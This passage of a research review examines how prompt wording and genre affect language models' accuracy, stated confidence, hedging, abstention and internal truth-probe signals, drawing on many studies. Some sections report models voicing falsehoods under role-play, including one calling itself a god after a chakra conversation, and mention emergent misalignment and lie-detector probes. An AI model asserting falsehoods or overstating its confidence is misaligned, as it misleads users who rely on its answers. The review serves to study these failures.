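In the same tests by Xia and colleagues, stated confidence varied even less across the rewordings, by .01 to .02. It also barely changed when a model gave a different answer to the same question, so it was stable partly because it was insensitive to the answer given. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

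If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10 on a test where it scores 80% and 0.65 on one where it scores 25%. A prompt style that makes questions harder will then appear to worsen the model's calibration, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

Kim and Kang also placed other answers after "Guess:" and had the models fill in only the probability. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer received .114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four tests, the standard form of a correct answer received .056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. Changing the form of a correct answer could therefore affect the models' confidence more than replacing it with a wrong one.

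According to Kim and Kang, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that a chat model has higher confidence in its own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

There is less evidence on larger commercial models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the request for a confidence score on 100 questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the ranking of questions by confidence was fairly stable, but the correlation would be the same if one wording had lowered every score by 20 points.

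### Failures in reading the answers

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured accuracy alongside both kinds of confidence. Their main analysis covers ten post-trained open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three text-classification tests and two multiple-choice tests. The five prompts were a plain instruction, a reordered instruction, three worked examples, a request to reason step by step, and no instruction except "The answer is:".

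Across all prompts except the step-by-step one, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 92. The largest gap was for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. Its worst score was therefore at most 8%, while guessing would give about 50%. Many of its replies were probably in a form the scoring program couldn't read, rather than wrong. Model size didn't reliably predict the gap.

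Karmakar and Chatterjee showed that the scoring caused the low accuracy they measured under the step-by-step prompt. On ARC-Challenge, five models averaged 80% under the other four prompts and 14% under this one. The scoring program looked for the answer at the start of the reply, where the model had written something like "Let's" or "First". The average rose to 76% when they searched the same replies for a final answer, and to 81% when they had each model add one answer letter at the end of its reasoning.

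Calibration results also depend on how confidence is calculated. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.30, the other three options a total of 0.10, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its confidence in A is 0.30 if we count everything, or 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 if we count only the four options. Researchers report expected calibration error (ECE) from both versions under the same name. The choice changed ECE by .149 on average, and in one case from .891 to .066. The change was largest with worked examples (.247) and smallest with the reordered instruction (.085), so an apparent effect of the prompt on calibration may come from the choice of formula.

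Some problems with confidence weren't artefacts of scoring. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, all five main models greatly overstated their confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token confidence | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | .497 | .783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | .315 | .673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | .192 | .608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | .085 | .625 |
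| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | .125 | .707 |

The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on average, and they were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was often calibrated at least as well as token confidence.

These averages leave out prompts that too often failed to produce a readable confidence number. With the plain instruction, Mistral-7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the positive-or-negative questions, but with some other prompts it nearly always gave one. An average over only the readable replies would have hidden this failure.

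### Averaging over paraphrases

If confidence depends on wording, one remedy is to ask the same question in several ways. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, did this with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or spread over up to six paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers disagreed. They call their outcome "calibration", but they measured AUROC, which the table gives as a percentage.

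| Model | Questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing helped the two post-trained models and made almost no difference to the base model. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, it improved AUROC without lowering accuracy. We therefore learn more from a post-trained model's answer to a new wording than from another answer to the old one. An assistant that gives the same wrong answer 12 times to one wording looks certain, but paraphrasing the question may expose the error.

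Cox and colleagues also conclude that post-training makes models more sensitive to wording. They divided the variation between wordings by the total variation, and with two wordings on TriviaQA this share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model. By their calculation, a model that ignored wording would have a share of about 17%, so the base model was also quite sensitive to wording. Post-training is known to make a model's answers to the same wording vary less, which would raise the share even if the model reacted no more strongly to a new wording. The conclusion is plausible but not well established, because it rests on only one pair of models from 2023.

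There is better evidence that post-training inflates confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same models on multiple-choice questions. Even when both versions chose the same answer, the post-trained one was systematically more confident. Dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using the correct answers, removed most of this excess. It cut ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5-14B.

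### Hedging

A direct test of register would ask the same factual questions in casual, academic and exam wording, then count hedges, refusals to guess, and errors. Two experiments described earlier come close. GPT-3 was vaguer with TruthfulQA's chat prompt than with the question alone, and the models that Trhlik and colleagues tested hedged most when the prompt set no writing task. Genre can evidently change how definite a model's answers are, but neither experiment shows whether the answers that became more cautious were the ones most likely to be wrong.

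Small base models seem to pick up the hedging habits of a register without learning to hedge when they lack knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared hedging on familiar topics with hedging on topics unlike the training text. GPT-2 Medium, which was trained on web pages, hedged 4.0% of the time on familiar topics and 3.7% on unfamiliar ones. A model trained on Wikipedia almost never hedged, even on unfamiliar topics such as time machines. A model trained on classical Chinese hedged on familiar topics, where its sources use phrases such as "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy.

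Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, looked at unprompted hedging in five much larger open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we treat a hedge as a warning of error, its AUROC is:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) ÷ 2

Here that gives 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2, or about 0.57, close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues report for a scale with three levels of certainty.

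The formula separates tone from useful information about errors. Suppose a casual style led a model to add "I think" to a further 20% of wrong answers and a further 20% of right ones. The shares with a hedge would rise to 44.7% of wrong answers and 31.1% of right ones. The model would sound less certain, but the AUROC would stay at 0.57, and a reader would be no better at spotting the errors.

Sadi and colleagues removed information that people often leave out of casual questions, though they didn't vary register. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers they hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be chance. The system prompt called for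 accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging throughout.

Developers can also shift a model's stated confidence on purpose. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SteerConf, which prompts a model for its confidence in a range of tones, from cautious to confident, and combines the results. A lower figure in the cautious tone doesn't by itself mean that the model has detected a mistake.

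### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose stating an exam-style scoring rule in the prompt: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed number of points, t, for abstaining. If t is 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would average only 0.60 points.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters follow this rule. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher t should have made the models abstain more.

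Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037. For these models, the replies an exam allows matter far more than its marking scheme. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

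Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true/false logic problems and changed nothing else. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option made little difference on four-option questions.

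Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have solved the problems they abstained on, because they got about 66% of them right once "Unknown" was removed as an option. Corrected for guessing, however, that score implies that the models could solve only about a third of them. Offering "Unknown" also changes the task. Both collections include problems whose premises don't settle the answer, which makes "Unknown" correct, so a model has some reason to consider it.

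An earlier turn in a conversation can make a model abstain more or less often. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models saw a claim and then evidence that didn't settle it. When the assistant had confidently made the claim in an earlier turn, Gemma abstained 32 points less often than with no claim. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as abstaining, so the rise may reflect the request rather than the user's tone.

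## Evidence from inside the models

When a change of genre leads a model to give a false answer, the model may still represent the claim as false internally, much as a novelist can write dialogue for a character who believes in astrology. Or the genre may have changed the internal representation too, so that nothing in the model distinguishes the false claim from a true one. The answer looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes each token.

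### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs hundreds or thousands of statements through a model, half of them true and half false. At one layer, usually at the last token of each statement, the researcher records the activations, a list of numbers h₁, h₂ and so on. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

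probability that the statement is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. The weights together define what researchers call a truth direction. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements, usually by AUROC. (Joshi and colleagues' probe was different, because it read only the question and predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful.)

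A high AUROC shows that the activations differ between the true and false statements, but the difference may reflect something other than truth. In a set of simple facts, the true statements are also more likely as text, more widely believed, and closer to what a helpful assistant would say. Jayabahu points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) that if a probe is trained only on cases where the truth and the expected answer coincide, we can't tell which of the two it measures.

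Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that pull truth apart from the things it usually goes with:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers, with examples, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- A character's belief: the prompt gives the model a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but doesn't have to say so.
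- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

Eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in the statements they were trained on, each failed at least one of three tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

Probes have a harder time separating truth from popular belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations of them and on short question answering. But it also notes that such probes are likely to capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. Misconceptions such as the one about knuckles fall outside that overlap, so probes are hardest to trust on the questions where genre should matter most.

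### Typing errors, odd word order and translation

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a valid probe should keep working when the phrasing changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the truth signal survives changes to the surface of a statement. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four collections of statements, including TruthfulQA and MMLU questions joined to one of their possible answers. They altered the statements in five ways:

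- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- negating the statement, which reverses whether it is true
- changing the word order to imitate Yoda, the *Star Wars* character
- translating it into French or Spanish by machine

Probes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of at least .96 on simple, unaltered statements. AUROC fell as the text became less familiar to the model. Haller and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the tokens poorly, and summarised how fast AUROC fell in each case as its slope against perplexity.

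| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle and depends on how closely a statement resembles the training text. The decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, so it wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know.

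They also suggest that larger models may be less robust, but the slopes are poor evidence for this. They call the slopes standardised, but at least one is below −1, which is impossible for a standardised slope with one predictor, so the figures must be on some other scale. If they show the change in AUROC per unit of perplexity, a model with lower perplexity on garbled text will have a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC. The 70-billion-parameter Llama may look less robust partly because it predicts garbled text better.

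The whole result could also mean that the knowledge survives and only the probe fails to transfer. Haller and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because they trained new probes on each set of altered statements. The explanation does hold for negation. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, but probes retrained on negated statements did as well as before.

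Retraining the probes doesn't rule out every possible fault in them. The researchers always used the layer that worked best on the original statements and always read the last token, so a signal that had moved to another layer or token would look lost. The alterations may also obscure the fact being tested. A few typos in a short statement can garble the one name it depends on, and failure on that statement wouldn't show that the model had lost the fact. The model's answers also got worse when the researchers asked it whether each statement was correct. That counts against a fault in the probes alone, but we would also expect it if the typos had made the statements unreadable.

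None of the five changes is a change of genre. Haller and colleagues note that rewording statements into less common forms would be more natural, but hard to automate without changing the meaning. Their results fit the explanation that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy, though translation fits less well because it lowered AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. If that explanation is right, a fluent forum post shouldn't weaken the truth signal much, since forum posts are common in training text.

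### Signals that flip during a conversation

Changing the text before a statement can change a probe's output even if the statement stays the same. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes respond to the preceding sentences, often even when those sentences should have no bearing on the truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the truth directions with and without context become more alike in a model's middle layers but never coincide.

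In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the factuality signal through whole conversations, mainly in the post-trained Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with the answer already filled in, and trained a probe on the activations at that answer to predict whether it was factual. For each question, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score, then added up the differences. A negative total, or margin, means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

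The researchers' first probe failed an easy test. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the margin turned negative. The probe had apparently measured which answer suited the situation rather than which was factual. They therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to give the factual answer a high score in both.

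They then replayed two conversations, written by other models or people, as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows how accurately Gemma answered questions afterwards.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
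| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The internal signal followed the same pattern. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly stable, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic turned negative. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because people disagree about the factual answers to some questions about consciousness.

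The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras moved the signal part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

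A question written like a forum post doesn't give the model a role to play or earlier claims to stay consistent with. In the closest test, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 write two science fiction stories, then replayed each one as if Gemma had written it at a user's request. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the signal for related questions hardly changed. After a story about a language model becoming conscious, it changed more, but still much less than after the conversations. Two stories are limited evidence, but they suggest that genre without role-play has a small effect on the signal in a post-trained model. The signal's stability on general facts also suggests that the effect wouldn't spread to unrelated questions.

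A forum thread in which the model's own earlier posts defend a myth would be more like the chakra conversation. The distinction may also not hold for a base model, which has no assistant role to maintain and continues a forum thread as one of its members.

### Playing Darwin

Role-play doesn't always flip the signal. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from history, such as Charles Darwin. They then compared false claims that the character would have believed ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They induced the roles in four ways:

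- a system prompt that describes the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the context
- further training on 300 answers written in character
- "character training", which also trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that voice

For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

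Prompting was enough to change what the models said. When Llama was given the system prompt, a judge rated all of its answers to questions about its identity as in character. To see whether the models treated the claims as true, the researchers rescaled the probe scores so that an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. They also inserted a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, asked whether it was sure, and separately tested whether it used the claim in later reasoning. The table gives results for Llama.

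| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures aren't fully comparable. The character-training figure is measured relative to claims the character would have rejected, while the emergent-misalignment figure comes from statements that deny or praise historical atrocities. Still, a model trained on answers in character spoke fluently as Darwin but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged, though it defended 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted. Models given only a prompt or biographical facts defended the false beliefs even less often. If playing a whole character changes the internal signal this little, the style of a single question should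 change it less.

That conclusion depends on the probe, so Sturgeon and colleagues tested it. They trained a separate classifier to tell the claims a character would believe from those the character would reject. It was right 95% of the time, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't simply measuring what the character would say. They also retrained the truth probe on the models that had learned to answer in character, and the new probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the original.

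The researchers also tested the probe, which they had trained on plain text, on statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama, it still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of .92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The result at those earlier layers is clearly a failure of the probe to transfer, because the same model still separated true from false statements at a deeper layer.

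Role-play lowered the probe's scores for most kinds of statement, but least for falsehoods that the character would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues say that neutral facts in place of the character's biography don't reproduce this gap, but their results support this only for Qwen. On Llama, encyclopedia-style facts produced gaps of 0.33 and 0.36, about 40% of the 0.88 produced by the biography. Some of the shift in Llama may therefore come from having any factual text in the context, which is the sort of effect that a genre could have. However, the Llama figures are weak evidence either way, because they appear to come from layer 30, where the probe failed on chat format.

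Von Klinski and colleagues object that the false claims in this study appeared in the user's turn, so the model might not have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's turn, but they still supplied the statements. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected 8,916 answers that three models had written, either as ordinary assistants or as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers followed the same character description. The new probe was the best at separating true answers from false ones, which shows that the models' activations still differed between the two during role-play.

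Differences between the experiments help to reconcile the two sets of results. Gemma's signal flipped in long conversations about the role itself, while Llama's barely moved on questions about the science of a character's time. The probes were also trained differently. A flipped signal shows that one direction in the model's activations no longer separates true from false in the usual way, but another direction may still do so.

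### Comparing two likelihoods

Researchers can also look for a truth signal without training a probe. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compare how likely a model is to write a claim after the introduction "The following statement is factually true" and after the same introduction with "false" in place of "true":

evidence = (log-probability after "true" − log-probability after "false") ÷ number of tokens

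confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−evidence))

They average the evidence over five pairs of introductions. The method could cancel the effect of style because both terms concern the same wording. Suppose a ten-token claim has these (invented) log-probabilities:

| Wording | After "true" | After "false" | Difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −20 | −23 | 3 | 57% |
| Casual, with style unrelated to truth | −28 | −31 | 3 | 57% |
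| Casual, with style typical of false claims | −28 | −29 | 1 | 52% |

In the second row, the probability of the casual wording falls by the same amount after both introductions, so the difference and the confidence stay the same. In the third row, the model associates casual wording with false claims, so its probability falls less after "false" and the confidence decreases. The contrast can therefore remove the effect of unfamiliar wording, but not the effect that the mixture account predicts, in which style is a clue about reliability.

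Srey and colleagues show mathematically how much cancellation helps. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, and true and false claims have the assumed frequencies, then:

calibration error ≤ (σ ÷ 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

Here, ρ is the correlation between the two errors, and calibration error is a root-mean-square variant of ECE. With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The formula doesn't show whether the errors are correlated, which depends on the model.

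The study tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on short true and false statements in eight languages. In the table, "direct question" means asking the model whether the statement is true and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of the two introductions | .115 | .689 |
| Direct question | .206 | .694 |
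| Likelihood after "true" alone | .290 | .631 |
| Likelihood after "false" alone | .293 | .603 |

The contrast separated true statements from false ones better than either likelihood alone, and about as well as the direct question. Its low ECE is less impressive, because ECE was lowest in Hindi and Thai (.060 and .064), where AUROC was only .581 and .601. In those languages, the method gave nearly every statement a confidence close to 50%, and ECE was low because half the statements were true. When Srey and colleagues made 90% of the statements true or 90% false, ECE rose to as much as 0.4 unless they adjusted the formula to match the new proportion.

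Changing the format gives some evidence that the cancellation works. In the post-trained models, switching from plain text to chat format cut the direct question's AUROC from .751 to .550, close to chance, but the contrast's AUROC fell only from .678 to .652. In chat format, the models evidently still had some information about which statements were true, even when a direct question failed to bring it out.

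Srey and colleagues didn't vary register or genre. The largest change of wording in their study is translation. AUROC fell from .778 in English to .581 in Hindi, but the drop may reflect weaker knowledge or weaker reading of Hindi as well as style. To test the method on genre, they could reword English claims, including common misconceptions, in forum, exam and academic styles and check whether the difference between the two likelihoods stays the same.

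## Evidence from collected queries and trials with users

Most of the experiments so far used questions that researchers wrote or had a language model reword. The results apply to ordinary use only if people's own prompts differ from test questions in the same ways. Many real prompts are more casual than test questions, but they also leave out more information.

### What real prompts look like

The most detailed comparison concerns requests for code, not factual questions. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) collected 718 opening messages that developers had sent to coding assistants. They compared these with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing and extending software. GPT-5.4 classified the style and content of each message and problem statement.

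| Property | Real prompts | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 87% casual | 94% formal |
| Most common sentence type | Commands (51%) | Statements (89%) |
| States only the problem, with little or no context | 88% | 7% |
| Average length | 1,427 characters | 1,672 to 2,776 characters, depending on the benchmark |

Average prompt length differs less than content does, so length is a poor guide to whether a prompt contains the information the model needs.

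A casual rewording represents only some of the prompts people send. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that prompts in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, are on average about ten times as long as prompts to assistants that search the web. Many real prompts ask for help with writing, and these can be formal and polished, according to the guidelines for human raters in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026).

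Kim and colleagues also tested style and content separately. They wrote several versions of each of 381 problems, keeping the correct solution the same. Seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, had an average success rate 6.4 percentage points lower with short, casual requests like those of real users than with the original descriptions. Changing only the style had small effects that differed between models. Adding a description of what the software should do raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while adding steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

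These figures may overstate the loss on a typical benchmark problem. The researchers chose problems whose original descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to vary, so there was more information to remove than in a typical description.

### Features of questions that go with errors

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied which features of a question are associated with wrong answers. Their 369,837 queries, which they describe as "real-world", come from 13 public question sets rather than chat logs. Most are from TriviaQA, SQuADv2 and HotpotQA, whose questions people wrote for quizzes or research. Only BoolQ and WikiQA, which supply about 4% of the total, consist of questions that people typed into search engines.

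For each question, the researchers collected six paraphrases and had GPT-4o answer them. They called a question "safe" if none of the six answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. They scored each answer by giving a weight of 0.6 to a language model's verdict and a combined 0.4 to two measures of word overlap, with a threshold of 0.5. Word overlap alone could never reach the threshold, so the verdict decided every case. This scoring avoids the problems with exact matching described earlier.

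GPT-4o also labelled most of the 17 linguistic features, and a statistical model related them to the risk categories:

log odds of a riskier category = effects of the features + effect of the question set + effect of the answer format − cutoff

A feature's odds ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds that a question is risky. If a question has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.38 raises them to about 0.6, which is a 37% chance.

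The table's odds ratios come from a version of the model that leaves out question set and answer format. The last column comes from a separate analysis that compares questions with and without a feature, after balancing the two groups on their other features, question set and format. Watson and colleagues gave no adjusted figure where too few questions were comparable.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in the chance of being risky |
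|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Negation | 1.36 | Not estimated |
| Unclear reference, such as "he" with no name | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
| Clear purpose | 0.85 | Not estimated |
| Answerability | 0.33 | Not estimated |

Answerability has the strongest association, but it partly describes the task rather than how the question is written. A question counts as answerable if it has a verifiable answer in the supplied text or in common knowledge. When the model had a passage to extract the answer from, 8% of questions were risky, compared with 45% when it had to answer openly.

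Lack of specificity is more informative because its association with errors remains after the adjustment, but it may not cause all of the extra errors. GPT-4o both labelled the questions and answered them, so it may have applied the "vague" label to some questions that it found hard for other reasons. A vague question also has several reasonable answers but usually only one reference answer, so a sensible reply can count as a hallucination.

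None of the 17 features measures formality, so the study can't show whether a casual register matters. Some features, such as vagueness and unclear reference, are probably more common in casual questions, and rare words are probably more common in academic ones. If so, comparing casual and academic questions from a chat log would mix the effect of register with the much larger effect of vagueness.

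### Removing information and adding it

To show the effect of missing information, an experimenter has to vary what is left out of the same question. Sadi and colleagues, whose hedging results appeared earlier, did this with 142 questions and five open models. The table gives the outcome for every prompt, including those the models didn't try to answer.

| Outcome | Full question | Main subject removed |
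|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Removing the subject cut the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points but did not increase the share of wrong ones. The models instead asked for clarification on many questions they would have answered correctly in full, and asking is often the best response. A model answered both versions in 469 cases. In 97 of these, only the answer to the full version was correct, and in 20, only the answer to the reduced version was, a net loss of 16 percentage points in accuracy.

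The two graders had marked most of the requests for clarification as wrong, which could easily have hidden this result. The researchers noticed before the analysis and reclassified 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to the reduced questions. Without that correction, close to 68% of the replies to reduced questions would have counted as wrong.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) instead added information to underspecified questions. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, they used a small language model to find such questions in four public question sets. The model flagged 16% of TriviaQA and 53% of FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, but its labels matched those of experts only 77% of the time. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered clearer versions of the flagged questions, their scores for overlap with the reference answers changed by −1.6 to +20.3 points.

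For example, the reference answer to the question in the paper's title is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Leicester has played in the English football league called the Championship, so GPT-4o may have interpreted the question differently.

In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) tested 19 models on a wider range of question sets. A language model reworded each question using background text with the answer removed. Accuracy rose by 13 points on average. On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

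However, the model that reworded the questions also saw the correct answers. A second model discarded rewrites that revealed more of the answer than the original question did, but it could miss subtler hints. In one example, a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals became a question about which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The new wording removes an ambiguity, but only someone who knew the expected answer would know to remove it. Huang and colleagues also gave their rewriting models the answers, and describe their results as an upper bound.

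When Majurski and Matuszek had a model reword each question and answer it in a single reply, the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewording and answering need to be separate steps. Another possible explanation is that the model had no access to the correct answer while rewording the question.

### How much missing information could explain

The missing-information explanation from the theory section predicts a loss that depends on two quantities:

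loss = extra share of casual questions that lack something important × accuracy lost on each

Suppose an extra 25% of casual questions omit something important, and each omission lowers the score by 28 points, as in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. Casual questions would then score 7 points lower overall, even if register had no effect. If a typical omission lowers the score by only 10 points, the difference would be 2.5 points. The smaller figure may be more realistic, since few people leave out the main subject of their question.

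These amounts are at least as large as most of the losses that style caused in experiments that kept the information the same. Informal wording made hardly any difference for the open models that answered without search. Missing information could therefore explain all of a gap of several points between casual and formal questions. None of these studies measured how often factual questions in real chats lack important information, so we can't say how much of any actual gap it explains.

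### Exam questions in people's own words

In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people consulted GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B before answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They could write whatever they liked to the model but could not copy and paste the question. The main study had 650 participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

The researchers also tested the models alone, either requiring a single-letter reply after five worked examples or giving the model the question and options and letting it reply freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The columns for users cover participants who could consult the model without first answering on their own.

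| Subject | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, free reply | Users with GPT-4o | Llama, free reply | Users with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 74 | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | 49 | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 44 | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 96 | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

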